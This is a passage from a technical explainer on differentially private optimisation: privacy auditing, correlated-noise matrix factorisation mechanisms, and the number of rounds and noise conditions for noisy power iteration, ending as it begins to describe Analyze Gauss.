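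A low measured ε may also mean that the attack was weak. Inserting a canary gradient works best when the auditor can see the transcript, but on ordinary data with only the final model, it did worse than inserting a mislabelled image. The auditors also replaced all other gradients with zeros and simulated 100,000 runs with the canary and 100,000 without it. The measured ε then came close to the linear-loss estimate, except in very short runs. The zeros remove interference from other records, so that interference explains some of the gap in the table, and a better attack might overcome it.

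Audits without subsampling agree with the theory for q = 1. Annamalai cites two studies in which the leakage from the final model closely matched the privacy bound for the whole transcript. Hiding the earlier rounds of full-data training therefore does not reliably add privacy.

### Power iteration and graph diffusion

Power iteration usually reads all n records in every round, so any privacy benefit from hiding the transcript would have to come from contraction. The contraction lemma does not apply, however, because it requires an update that never increases distances, and power iteration's update can increase them. For the three-person matrix from the first section, which has eigenvalues 3 and 1, a round roughly triples the angle between two vectors near the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 and divides it by about three near the leading eigenvector. Rescaling to length 1 can also separate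 two short vectors that were close together.

Dividing by a fixed upper bound on the largest eigenvalue, instead of by the vector's length, would make the multiplication contractive. But the vector would shrink whenever the bound is too high. If the bound is twice the true eigenvalue, ten rounds reduce the original vector's contribution to about a thousandth of its initial size, while the noise added in each round stays the same size.

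PageRank-style diffusion avoids this problem. It ranks the nodes of a network by repeatedly spreading scores along links, and in each round it mixes in a fixed vector v:

x ← 0.85 · Px + 0.15 · v.

If P is a normalised link matrix that never lengthens a vector, each round shrinks differences to at most 85% of their size, so less than 4% of a difference remains after 20 rounds. The fixed vector keeps the scores from shrinking to zero. For Gaussian noise and a fixed sensitivity per round, the two lemmas limit the Rényi loss to that of a transcript of about 12 rounds, however long the diffusion runs. Feldman and colleagues' theorem also covers other norms and noise distributions. In 2024, Rongzhe Wei, Eli Chien and Pan Li used amplification by iteration for a private form of personalised PageRank with Laplace noise.

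No comparable theorem appears to exist for noisy power iteration. Ene and Nguyen, like Koskela and colleagues, set their noise to protect the full transcript. The contraction near the leading eigenvector suggests that the last rounds could hide some of the earlier leakage. A proof would have to handle the rounds before the vector nears that eigenvector, as well as neighbouring datasets whose eigengap is so small that the iteration barely contracts.

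## Noise that is correlated from one round to the next

The methods described so far draw fresh noise in every round, independent of the noise in earlier rounds. SGD can do better, because its position depends only on the running sum of the gradients. If gₜ is the clipped gradient of round t and zₜ the noise, then

wₜ = w₀ − η(g₁ + … + gₜ) − η(z₁ + … + zₜ).

If every round adds independent noise of standard deviation s, the running sum of the gradients has an error of s√t after t rounds. If later noise cancelled part of the earlier noise, the running sum would be more accurate, even if each gradient were noisier. Pillutla and colleagues illustrate this with 40 rounds of a simple linear problem. Independent noise gave an average error of 1.10 in the individual gradients and 6.02 in the running sums. Correlated noise with the same privacy guarantee gave average errors of 1.70 and 2.34.

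To keep the formulas short, we assume that the clipping bound is 1, neighbouring datasets differ by blanking out one record, and each person takes part in only one round. If neighbouring datasets instead differ by replacing one record with another, all the noise below doubles.

### A binary tree over eight rounds

With independent noise and a noise multiplier of σ, the last of T running sums has an error of σ√T. Adding noise directly to each running sum is no better, because a record used in round 1 changes all T sums. The sensitivity is therefore √T, and every sum needs noise of σ√T.

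The binary-tree method, which several groups proposed independently around 2010, adds noise to partial sums of different lengths. For eight rounds there are 15 partial sums: the eight single gradients, four sums of two (rounds 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8), two sums of four, and the total. Each running sum is then the sum of a few of these noisy partial sums.

| Running sum up to round | Noisy parts to add |
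|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3 |
| 4 | 1–4 |
| 5 | 1–4, 5 |
| 6 | 1–4, 5–6 |
| 7 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 |
| 8 | 1–8 |

Each record affects four parts. For example, a record used in round 5 affects the parts covering rounds 5, 5–6, 5–8 and 1–8. The sensitivity of the whole list is therefore √4 = 2, and each part needs noise of 2σ. No running sum uses more than three parts, so the largest error is 2σ√3, or about 3.5σ.

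For eight rounds this is worse than independent noise, whose largest error is 2.8σ, but the tree's error grows much more slowly. When T is a power of two, a record affects log₂T + 1 parts and a running sum uses at most log₂T, so the largest error is σ√(log₂T · (log₂T + 1)). This first drops below the error of independent noise at 32 rounds. At 1,024 rounds it is 10.5σ, compared with 32σ for independent noise.

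The noise is correlated across rounds because the algorithm draws the noise for each part once and reuses it. The running sums for rounds 4 to 7 include the noise for part 1–4, but the sum for round 8 does not. The algorithm can add noise to a part as soon as its last gradient arrives, so the method works during training.

Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling*, built a training algorithm on the tree. They called it DP-FTRL, after an older method named "follow the regularised leader". In each round it adds the new gradient to the tree, reads off the noisy running sum s, and chooses the parameters w that minimise

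sᵀw + ‖w − w₀‖²/(2η).

If w can take any value, the minimum is at w₀ − ηs, the point SGD would reach with the tree's noise in place of independent noise. The privacy guarantee holds for any order of the records, so it does not depend on random batches. Later authors also use the name DP-FTRL for training with other kinds of correlated noise.

### Factorising the running-sum matrix

The tree is one member of a large family. Let G be the matrix whose rows are the T gradients, and let A be the T × T matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. The rows of AG are the running sums. A matrix factorisation mechanism writes A as a product BC and releases

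B(CG + Z) = AG + BZ,

where Z is independent normal noise. The rows of CG are the quantities that receive noise, and B combines them into running sums. For the eight-round tree, C has 15 rows, one for each part, and B has eight, one for each row of the table above.

The columns of C determine the sensitivity. A record used in round t changes only row t of G, by a vector of length at most 1. CG then changes by at most the length of column t of C. Noise with a standard deviation of σ times the longest column therefore gives μ = 1/σ. The rows of B determine how much of this noise reaches each running sum, so the largest error in any coordinate is

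σ · (length of B's longest row) · (length of C's longest column).

DP-SGD with independent noise is the case where C is the identity matrix and B = A, so the columns of C have length 1 and the last row of B has length √T. Adding noise directly to the running sums is the case where C = A and B is the identity matrix, so the longest column of C has length √T and the last row of B has length 1.

This guarantee still holds when each gradient depends on earlier noisy results, as it does with independent noise. Sergey Denisov and others proved this for correlated noise in 2022.

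If C is invertible, the release equals A(G + C⁻¹Z). A developer can therefore keep the DP-SGD program and replace only its noise. In the simplest version, the noise in round t is zₜ − γzₜ₋₁, where zₜ is a fresh draw and γ is between 0 and 1. The noise in the running sum is then

zₜ + (1 − γ)(z₁ + … + zₜ₋₁).

A larger γ cancels more of the old noise but lengthens the columns of C, so the fresh draws must be larger. With T = 1,024 rounds and γ = 1 − 1/√T ≈ 0.97, each fresh draw has a standard deviation of 4.0σ. The noise in a single gradient rises from σ to 5.6σ, while the largest error in a running sum falls from 32σ to 5.7σ.

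Cancelling noise over more than one round reduces the error further. One choice is to set both B and C to the square root of A. The first column of this square root is 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and so on, and each later column is shifted down by one. Each round then subtracts half of the previous draw, an eighth of the one before, a sixteenth of the one before that, and so on. This choice has the smallest maximum error of any Toeplitz factorisation, meaning one that repeats the same pattern in every column. Numerical optimisation over all factorisations gives a slightly smaller error. The table shows the largest error in any running sum, in units of σ. The tree column follows from the formula above, and Pillutla and colleagues report the other values.

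| Rounds | Independent noise | Binary tree | Square root of A | Best factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.83 | 3.46 | 1.72 | 1.51 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 2.39 | 2.11 |
| 1,024 | 32.0 | 10.5 | 3.27 | 2.96 |
| 2,048 | 45.3 | 11.5 | 3.49 | 3.18 |

No factorisation can have an error below σ · ln(2T + 1)/π, so the remaining room for improvement is small.

The error in the running sums is only a stand-in for the quality of the trained model. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) analyses the model's loss directly. It gives precise bounds for linear regression and proves that correlated noise improves on DP-SGD. The gain depends on the condition number (how unevenly the loss curves in different directions) and the effective dimension (roughly, how many directions matter).

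### Making the noise affordable

With the best factorisation, round t needs a weighted sum of up to t noise vectors, each as long as the model's parameter vector. This can be too slow for thousands of rounds and billions of parameters.

A banded factorisation sets every entry of C to zero except those on the diagonal and the h − 1 diagonals below it. The program then needs only the last h − 1 noise vectors to compute the next one, so time and memory grow with h instead of T. A buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) factorisation builds each column of C from a few exponentially decaying sequences and stores one vector, called a buffer, for each sequence. In Pillutla and colleagues' calculations, four buffers gave an error of 3.27σ at 1,024 rounds, the same to two decimal places as the error from using the square root of A.

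*DP-λCGD* (Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead further by using a matrix with a single parameter, like γ above. A pseudo-random generator produces the noise, so the program can recreate an earlier draw instead of storing it. The paper reports better accuracy than DP-SGD at almost the same speed and with no extra memory.

### When one person takes part several times

A person who takes part in several rounds changes several rows of G. In the worst case all these changes point in the same direction. If C has no negative entries, CG then changes by the sum of the corresponding columns of C, and overlapping columns make that sum longer.

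Suppose each column of C contains 1 and, directly below it, 1/2. One participation gives a sensitivity of √1.25 ≈ 1.12. For two participations in adjacent rounds, the columns sum to (1, 1.5, 0.5), which has length 1.87. If the rounds are two apart, the sum is (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which has length 1.58.

If C has h bands and a person's rounds are at least h apart, the columns of C for those rounds do not overlap. E participations then multiply the sensitivity by √E, the same factor as for independent noise without sampling. The designer must therefore choose a participation rule before setting the noise. A typical rule allows each person at most E rounds, at least h apart. Another uses the same order of records in every pass. Anyone who takes part more often, or in rounds closer together, than the rule allows has a weaker guarantee than the reported one.

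### Accuracy at equal ε, and use on phones

Pillutla and colleagues reproduce a 2023 comparison on the image dataset CIFAR-10, with δ = 10⁻⁵ and batches of 500. Correlated noise without sampling gave higher accuracy than independent noise with sampling from about ε = 3 upwards, and lower accuracy below that. Correlated noise with sampling beat independent noise at every ε tested. The network had only about half a million parameters, and larger models with larger batches reach much higher accuracy at the same ε, so the experiment is better evidence for the relative gain from correlated noise than for the accuracy private training can achieve.

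Correlated noise is most useful where random sampling is impossible. Google has used it to train next-word-prediction models for mobile keyboards on data that stays on people's phones. A phone can take part only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, and the number of such phones varies with the time of day. The server therefore cannot draw a uniformly random batch, but correlated noise requires only limits on how many times a phone takes part and how soon it can do so again. It also suits models that must learn from data in the order it arrives, such as those that track changing user behaviour.

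### Adding random allocation

Correlated noise can also benefit from random batches where they are possible, but the privacy loss is harder to compute. One participation affects the noisy quantities of several rounds, so the rounds' losses cannot be computed separately and added up. An early solution divides the people into h groups and lets each group take part only in every h-th round. For a matrix with h bands, the privacy loss is then at most that of ordinary sampled DP-SGD with T/h rounds. This method is simple, but an attacker who knows someone's group has fewer rounds to search for that person's participation.

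Monte Carlo accounting, the random simulation that Chua and colleagues used for balls-and-bins sampling, allows more freedom. But the number of simulations it needs grows as 1/δ, and turning the result into an unconditional guarantee requires an algorithm that sometimes releases nothing.

*Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (Schuchardt and Kalinin, 2026) replaces the simulation with two deterministic bounds. It also studies balls-and-bins sampling, in which each person keeps the same random position in every pass. The attacker must distinguish pure noise from noise plus one of several patterns, where each pattern is the sum of the columns of C for one position.

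The first bound computes the Rényi loss. Expanding the α-th power of the probability ratio gives very many terms, which depend on how much the patterns overlap. If C has few bands, only patterns at nearby positions overlap, and a program can compute the sum one position at a time. The running time grows exponentially with the number of bands, so for wide bands the method ignores overlap between distant positions and adds a correction. Ignoring too much overlap increases the noise required. For a four-band matrix at ε = 2, ignoring all overlap between different positions raised the required σ from 1.07 to 1.94.

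This bound closely matches Monte Carlo results once ε is above roughly 2 to 4. The second bound works better for ε of 1 or less. It limits the privacy loss in each round assuming that earlier outputs have not revealed the person's position, and adds to δ the probability that they have. With σ set by these bounds, correlated noise remained more accurate than DP-SGD in a test on CIFAR-10 with ten passes.

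McKenna and Ganesh (2026), in *Better Batches, Better Privacy*, keep Monte Carlo accounting but make it faster and choose the batches differently. Each person takes part in exactly E rounds, on a schedule drawn at random from all those that keep the rounds at least h apart. For 1,024 rounds, four participations and ε = 4, the root-mean-square error in the running sums was 37% lower than with the group method and Poisson sampling. Across all their settings, the reduction ranged from 13% to 46%. The group method could use any number of bands, and with one band it is DP-SGD with Poisson sampling, so the reductions relative to DP-SGD are at least as large.

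At δ = 10⁻⁵, testing one noise level takes about 10.7 million simulations, which their program runs in about 45 minutes on an ordinary processor or 14 seconds on an H100 GPU. They also fine-tuned a Gemma 4 language model with two billion parameters on 80,000 PubMed records. With the same matrix C, their schedule reached the same training loss as the group method at an ε 9% to 39% smaller. Lower error in the running sums led directly to lower loss with a modified version of the Adam optimiser, but the link was weaker with standard Adam.

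### Where independent noise is enough

At small ε, sampling matters more than correlation. In McKenna and Ganesh's comparison, the error at ε = 1 was 75% higher for correlated noise on a fixed schedule without sampling than for the group method with sampling. It was 21% higher at ε = 4, and at ε = 8 the two had equal error.

Correlation also helps less when each person takes part more often. McKenna and Ganesh's improvement was 46% with one or two participations but 13% with sixteen. The reason, at least without sampling, is that someone who takes part in E rounds can change the sum of all gradients by E, so releasing even that sum alone requires Gaussian noise with standard deviation E/μ. Independent noise of √E/μ in each round gives the sum an error of √(TE)/μ over T rounds, so correlation can reduce this error by a factor of at most √(T/E). This factor is 16 for 1,024 rounds and four participations,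 but when everyone takes part in every round it is 1, so correlation cannot reduce the error.

Independent noise is therefore optimal for the final running sum in full-data gradient descent. Power iteration also uses everyone's data in every round, but it replaces its vector each time instead of adding to it, so there is no running sum in which later noise could cancel earlier noise.

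## How many rounds noisy power iteration should run

In power iteration, the noise added in each round enters the next multiplication, and no later round subtracts it. Under a fixed privacy budget μ, a run of T rounds also requires a noise multiplier of √T/μ, so a longer run adds more noise in every round. T must therefore be large enough for the vector to approach the leading eigenvector, but small enough that noise doesn't dominate the result.

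Without noise, the number of rounds follows from the eigenvalues. Each round multiplies the component along the i-th eigenvector vᵢ by λᵢ, so after T rounds the component along v₂ has shrunk by (λ₂/λ₁)^T relative to the one along v₁. A random unit vector has a component of about 1/√d along v₁, which makes the tangent of its angle to v₁ about √d. To bring this tangent down to a target ζ takes

T = ln(√d/ζ) / ln(λ₁/λ₂)

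rounds, or about ln(√d/ζ) · λ₁/(λ₁ − λ₂) when the eigengap is small. For d = 100 and ζ = 0.01, 10 rounds are enough if λ₂ is half of λ₁, but it takes about 690 if λ₂ is 99% of λ₁.

### Hardt and Price's method and its two noise conditions

The private power method of Hardt and Price starts from p random perpendicular vectors. In each round it multiplies them by A, adds independent normal noise to every entry and makes the results perpendicular again. A run of T rounds computes pT noisy products. When neighbouring matrices may differ by any matrix that never lengthens a vector, the noise has standard deviation

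τ = √(4pT ln(1/δ))/ε.

Their convergence theorem covers any noise, even noise that an adversary chooses after watching the run. For a single eigenvector, with G as the noise vector of a round and constants dropped, it has two conditions:

- The whole noise vector must be short compared with the eigengap: ‖G‖ ≤ ζ(λ₁ − λ₂).
- The part of it along v₁ must be small enough not to cancel the random start: |v₁·G| ≤ (λ₁ − λ₂)/√d.

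If the noise stays within both limits in every round, the tangent falls to ζ within a number of rounds of order ln(d/ζ) · λ₁/(λ₁ − λ₂) and then stays there. The proof shows that each round multiplies the tangent by at most the fourth root of λ₂/λ₁ until it reaches ζ, so the run takes at most about four times as many rounds as it would without noise.

Both conditions come from following the tangent through one round. If the current vector has a component c along v₁ and a perpendicular part of length s, the next tangent is at most

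(λ₂s + ‖G‖) / (λ₁c − |v₁·G|).

Near the end of a run, c is close to 1 and the noise in the denominator hardly matters. The tangent then settles at about ‖G‖/(λ₁ − λ₂), where the shrinkage in each round balances the new noise. This final error is large when the eigengap λ₁ − λ₂ is small.

The first rounds are sensitive to noise because the starting vector has only a small component along v₁, the direction the algorithm is meant to find. In 10,000 dimensions, a random unit vector has a component of about 0.01 along v₁, so the first product has a component of about 0.01λ₁. Noise of that size along v₁ can cancel it. If the noise vector is much longer than the product, the rescaled vector points in a nearly random direction and the algorithm has in effect started again. In a 2014 talk, Hardt and Price noted that the middle rounds tolerate more noise than either end, because by then the vector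 has a sizeable component along v₁ and later rounds can still correct mistakes.

Gaussian noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so its length is about τ√d but its component along v₁ is only about τ. The condition on the whole vector becomes τ√d ≤ ζ(λ₁ − λ₂), and the condition along v₁ becomes τ√d ≤ λ₁ − λ₂, which is weaker. Noise small enough for the final accuracy is therefore also small enough for the first rounds, up to constants.

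With k eigenvectors, the eigengap becomes λₖ − λₖ₊₁, and the limit on the noise within the target subspace is multiplied by √p − √(k − 1). For k = 10, this factor is 0.16 with p = 10 starting vectors and 1.47 with p = 20. Ten random vectors are likely to have almost no component along some direction of the ten-dimensional target subspace, and noise easily destroys that small component. Ten extra vectors make this unlikely, but they require √2 times as much noise because the algorithm computes twice as many products.

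Hardt and Price substitute the noise needed for privacy and obtain a final error of order τ√(d ln T)/(λ₁ − λ₂) for one eigenvector. Since τ grows as √T and T grows as λ₁/(λ₁ − λ₂), halving a small eigengap multiplies this bound by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The eigenvector's greater sensitivity to noise contributes a factor of 2, and the extra rounds contribute √2.

### Independent noise does less damage

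A bound that allows for an adversary is pessimistic about privacy noise, which is independent in every round. Once the vector is close to v₁, its component e along another eigenvector with eigenvalue λ₂ changes by

e ← (λ₂/λ₁)e + g/λ₁,

where g is the new noise in that direction. If g were the same in every round, e would settle at g/(λ₁ − λ₂). With independent draws the variances add instead, and e settles at a standard deviation of τ/√(λ₁² − λ₂²), which is much smaller when the eigengap is small.

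Suppose ten million people have records of length at most 1 in 100 dimensions, λ₁ is 100,000 and the other 99 eigenvalues are all 99,000. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, exact accounting gives τ = 3.7√T, which is 97 for 690 rounds, so the noise vector has a length of about 970. Dividing this length by the eigengap of 1,000 gives a worst-case tangent of 0.97, which is nearly useless. Treating the noise as independent between rounds gives a tangent of about 0.07, an angle of four degrees.

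Le and colleagues use this cancellation in the proof for their own variant of the algorithm. They split the effect of the noise into a part that adds up linearly over the rounds, where independent draws cancel, and a remainder small enough to bound one round at a time. Their squared error grows as the inverse square of the eigengap, compared with the inverse cube in the bound they derive from Hardt and Price's theorem. Halving the eigengap in the example above would also roughly double the error instead of multiplying it by 2.8.

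As long as the noise is small enough for the first rounds, running too many rounds is safer than running too few. In the example, halving T would leave a tangent of about 0.3, because the error from the random start would not yet have decayed. Doubling T would raise the noise error only from 0.07 to 0.10.

The eigengap depends on the private data, so a designer cannot use it directly to set T. *Federated Differentially Private Optimization via Low-Rank Preconditioning* (2026) applies Hardt and Price's theorem with a number of rounds fixed publicly in advance. Le and colleagues instead try values of T that are powers of two and choose among the outputs with a private selection method, which uses part of the privacy budget.

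### A wider gap

The eigengap λₖ − λₖ₊₁ can be tiny even when the eigenvalues fall steeply over a longer range. Hardt and Price conjectured that an algorithm with spare vectors should depend on a wider gap. They could not prove it because their argument requires the angle to the target subspace to shrink in every round, which may not happen at the higher noise level.

Balcan, Du and colleagues proved most of the conjecture in *An Improved Gap-Dependency Analysis of the Noisy Power Method* (2016). They choose a number q between k and p, and measure how far the current vectors are from capturing the top k directions, as seen through the top q. This distance shrinks in every round. The number of rounds needed is then of order ln(d/ζ) · λₖ/(λₖ − λ_q₊₁), and the noise may be as large as ζ(λₖ − λ_q₊₁), up to constants. The part of the noise within the top q directions must meet a stricter limit,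 but Gaussian noise that meets the main limit usually meets this one too. The theorem requires ζ to be small enough and q to be well below p.

The gain is largest when eigenvalues fall as a power of their rank. If λⱼ = 1/j² and k = 10, the consecutive gap is 17% of λ₁₀. With q = 20 and p = 40, the relevant gap is λ₁₀ − λ₂₁, which is 77% of λ₁₀. This larger gap reduces the required number of rounds by a factor of about 4.5, which lowers the privacy noise by a factor of 2.1. The final error is also divided by the gap, which is 4.5 times as large, so the error bound is about nine times smaller at the same p. However, the output is a 40-dimensional subspace that nearly contains the ten leading eigenvectors but does not identify them within it.

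### Fewer rounds through acceleration

Another way to save rounds is to add momentum. Aguié, Even and Massoulié (2026), in *Improved Analysis of the Accelerated Noisy Power Method*, study an update that also subtracts a multiple of the previous vector. For a single eigenvector it is

y ← Axₜ − βxₜ₋₁/ℓ + noise, followed by xₜ₊₁ ← y/‖y‖,

where ℓ is the length by which the algorithm divided in the previous round. The previous vector and ℓ both come from noisy outputs, so by post-processing the extra term causes no further privacy loss.

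After T ordinary rounds without noise, the starting vector's component along the ith eigenvector has been multiplied by λᵢ^T. With momentum β, the multiplier is a Chebyshev polynomial in λᵢ, which stays as small as possible for eigenvalues up to 2√β and grows very quickly above that. Setting β = λ₂²/4 makes this threshold equal to λ₂, so the polynomial stays small for every unwanted eigenvalue. The number of rounds needed then grows as √(λ₁/(λ₁ − λ₂)) instead of λ₁/(λ₁ − λ₂).

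In an earlier analysis, Xu (2023) obtained the same speed but required noise below roughly the eigengap times ζ^m, where m grows as the eigengap shrinks. Aguié and colleagues prove that Hardt and Price's conditions are enough, up to constants, and cannot be relaxed by more than a constant factor. The table applies the result to the earlier example with ten million people.

| | Without momentum | With momentum |
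|---|---|---|
| Rounds to shrink the tangent from 10 to 0.01 | 690 | 54 |
| Noise τ for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ | 97 | 27 |
| Final tangent, worst-case noise | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| Final tangent, independent noise | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The last row shows that momentum reduces computation much more than it reduces error. An accelerated run carries more of each round's noise into later rounds, and with independent noise this offsets most of the gain from the smaller τ. The offset is specific to spectra like this one, with many eigenvalues just below λ₁.

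The best β depends on λ₂, which is private. Aguié and colleagues suggest estimating λ₂ during the run from the noisy products, using one extra vector. In their experiments on artificial matrices, this worked about as well as the best fixed β. Values of β below λ₂²/4 also beat the ordinary method, but the algorithm did not converge at β = λ₁²/4.

### An error bound without an eigengap

All these results fail when λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, because there is then no single leading eigenvector to find. This may not matter to someone who only wants a direction in which the data vary a lot. If λ₂ is 99% of λ₁, for example, v₂ is at a right angle to v₁ but captures 99% as much of the variation.

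Hardt and Price also conjectured a bound for this weaker goal. Balcan and colleagues proved a version that takes about ln(d/ζ)/ζ rounds to approximate the matrix to within a relative error of ζ. Their noise limit is proportional to ζ² rather than the conjectured ζ, which makes it a hundred times stricter at ζ = 1%.

In September 2026, Ene and Nguyen analyzed the case of a single direction, using the independence of the noise. Their goal is a unit vector x with xᵀΣx ≥ (1 − r)‖Σ‖, where Σ is the unknown covariance matrix of the normal distribution behind the records, ‖Σ‖ is its largest eigenvalue and r is the relative error. The main part of the proof works instead with W, the average of the matrices yᵢyᵢᵀ over the records yᵢ, and its largest eigenvalue λ. With enough records, W is close to Σ, so a good vector for W is also good for Σ. Their algorithm runs clipped power iteration from a random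 start for about ln(d)/r rounds, then returns the vector from a randomly chosen round rather than the last one. The number of rounds depends only on d and the chosen error r, so it reveals nothing about the data.

Earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues compared the growth of the component along v₁ with that of the remaining components, an approach that needs a gap between them. The new proof follows a single number, the potential

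Φₜ = ln((v·xₜ)²),

where v is a leading eigenvector. The potential is never above zero, because both vectors have length 1. Without noise, one round changes v·x to λ(v·x)/‖Wx‖, so the potential rises by −ln(‖Wx‖²/λ²). No eigenvalue of W exceeds λ, so ‖Wx‖² is at most λ · xᵀWx. If Δₜ = λ − xₜᵀWxₜ is the variation that the current vector misses, the rise is at least

−ln(1 − Δₜ/λ) ≥ Δₜ/λ.

A round that starts from a poor vector must therefore make progress. A random start has (v·x₀)² ≥ 1/(2d) with reasonable probability, and in that case the potential can rise by at most ln(2d). The relative errors Δₜ/λ over all T rounds sum to at most ln(2d), so their average is at most ln(2d)/T. In 100 dimensions, this bound is 1% after 530 rounds. It also holds when the two leading eigenvalues are equal, since v can be any leading eigenvector.

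This argument bounds the average error over the rounds but not the error of the last round, so the algorithm returns the result of a random round. At least half of the rounds have an error at most twice the average.

Noise changes the potential in two ways. Its part along v sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, with an average of zero. Since v·x may be as small as about 1/√d, noise of size τ along v can change it by a relative amount of about τ√d/λ per round, and over T rounds these changes add up to about τ√(dT)/λ. The squared noise, by contrast, can lower the potential by an amount of order dτ²/λ² in every round, and these losses add up in proportion to T. Multiplying all the totals by λ/T gives the bound on the average error, up to a constant:

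λ ln(2d)/T + √(dτ²/T) + dτ²/λ.

The first term is what remains of the random start. The middle term is the noise that partly cancels over the rounds, and the last is the squared noise, which doesn't cancel.

The proof works only if the noise never wipes out the random start's overlap with v. It requires dτ²T/λ² ≤ 2⁻¹⁴, which keeps the total effect of the noise on the potential below one half, so that (v·x)² never falls below 1/(8d). With about 1/r rounds, this condition allows a noise length τ√d of order λ√r. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit on the noise length at r = 1% is 0.1λ in this proof, 0.01λ in Hardt and Price's conjecture and 0.0001λ in Balcan and colleagues' theorem. The conjecture and the theorem cover adversarial noise and measure the error differently, so the new proof accounts for only part of the difference.

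The complete private algorithm is guaranteed to succeed with a probability of only 1/64. This guarantee is low partly because the proof uses 1/12 for the chance of a good start, which is close to one half in high dimensions.

### How privacy keeps clipping inactive

The analysis treats each round as an exact multiplication plus noise, which is valid only if no contribution is clipped. A record y contributes y(yᵀx), which has length ‖y‖ · |yᵀx|. If y is normally distributed and x is chosen independently of it, ‖y‖ is at most about √(λd) and |yᵀx| is about √λ, up to logarithmic factors, so a clipping bound R of about λ√d is enough to avoid clipping. If x pointed along y, the contribution would have length ‖y‖², or up to about λd, and R would have to be √d times larger.

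The vectors in the run depend on the records, but because the algorithm is private, a record it has already used is almost as unlikely to exceed R as a fresh one. Ene and Nguyen prove this by comparing the run with one in which a fresh record replaces person i's, so that the vectors are independent of the original record. The clipped algorithm is private on every dataset, whether or not the records are normally distributed, so the argument is not circular.

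The reduction in R is large only in high dimensions. If the probability that a fresh record exceeds R must be at most 3e⁻²⁵, which suits 100,000 people and 1,000 rounds, then R is 121λ in 100 dimensions, compared with 291λ for a bound that allows for full alignment. In 10,000 dimensions, the two values are 757λ and about 11,500λ.

The algorithm also needs a public estimate of λ that is correct to within a factor of two. Ene and Nguyen describe private ways to obtain one, such as trying powers of two and selecting the best result privately. With that estimate, the number of people required for a relative error of r is, up to logarithmic factors,

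n ≈ d/r² + d/(εr).

The first part of the sample size is needed to estimate a population from a sample, even without privacy. Privacy adds the second part. For d = 100, r = 1% and ε = 1, the parts are 1,000,000 and 10,000. The second part is larger only when ε is smaller than r. An earlier algorithm needed the same sample size but took an impractical amount of computing time.

Gavin Brown had asked for an efficient algorithm with this sample size, and two groups found one within days of each other. Gu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Gap-Free Streaming PCA Beyond Rank-One Updates*, reach the same rate with a private version of Oja's algorithm that reads all the records in every round. They also use privacy to show that clipping stays inactive, and their result extends to sub-Gaussian data, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. To make success highly likely, they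 run the algorithm several times from the same random start and keep an output that is close to at least half of the outputs.

Ene and Nguyen write that they developed the proofs for the other solution with the AI models GPT 5.6 Sol and GPT 6 Astra on September 14, 2026. They started from their own earlier ideas, the adaptive thresholds from their work on private PCA and a martingale analysis of SGD, which tracks noise that averages zero given everything before it. They then verified and rewrote all the proofs.

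### The best number of rounds for a fixed budget

In the three-term bound, τ looks like a constant, and more rounds then seem only to help. Under a fixed privacy budget, however, τ grows with T. The noise on the average is proportional to R√T/(nε), and R is about λ√d. With constants and logarithms dropped, τ is therefore λ√(dT)/(nε). Writing a = d/(nε) and dividing the bound by λ gives a relative error of

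1/T + a + a²T.

The term from the random start shrinks as 1/T. The middle term no longer depends on T, because the gain from averaging over more rounds exactly offsets the extra noise in each round. The squared-noise term now grows with T. The sum is smallest at T = 1/a, where all three terms equal a.

For n = 100,000, d = 100 and ε = 1, a is 0.001:

| Rounds T | Random start, 1/T | Cancelling noise, a | Squared noise, a²T | Relative error |
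|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.101 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.011 |
| 300 | 0.0033 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0046 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | no guarantee |

The terms in the last row add up to 0.011, but that sum is not a valid bound. After the same substitution, the theorem's noise condition becomes a²T² ≤ constant, so the theorem applies only when T is at most a constant times 1/a. The product aT compares the noise that builds up along v over the whole run with the random start's component in that direction. When aT is large, the noise could erase that component before the vector turns towards v. A longer run can still succeed if there is a clear eigengap, because the component along v grows within a few rounds until it is too large for the noise to erase. After that, extra rounds add noise only slowly.

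The limit of 2⁻¹⁴ is small enough that it means T ≤ 1/(128a), which is 7 rounds in this example, before restoring the factors dropped from τ. With those factors included and the proof's unspecified constant set to 1, guaranteeing 530 rounds would require more than two billion people. The calculation is therefore a guide to how T should scale, not to the error of a particular run. It implies that doubling either the number of people or ε allows twice as many rounds and halves the smallest error, while doubling the dimension halves the number of rounds and doubles the smallest error.

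These errors are measured against W, the dataset's matrix. The actual target is the population's matrix Σ, and sampling adds a relative error of up to about √(d/n), or 3% in the example. By the simplified formula, the remaining error is 1.1% after 100 rounds, so running 1,000 rounds would take ten times the computation for little gain in total accuracy.

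## Reducing the noise in private eigenvector computation

The simplest alternative to adding noise in every round is to add it once, to the whole matrix A, and then compute the eigenvectors of the noisy matrix by any method. The second step causes no further privacy loss because it is post-processing. Cynthia Dwork, Kunal Talwar, Abhradeep Thakurta and Li Zhang analysed this approach in 2014 and called it Analyze Gauss.

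### One noisy copy of the matrix

Replacing record a with record b changes A by bbᵀ − aaᵀ. If every record has length at most 1, the squared entries of this difference sum to at most 2. The noise matrix must be symmetric, so the algorithm draws noise for the entries above the diagonal and copies it below. The copied entries give an attacker no new information, so only half of the squared change counts toward the privacy loss. If the noise has standard deviation s off the diagonal and √2·s on it, the total privacy loss is μ = 1/s.

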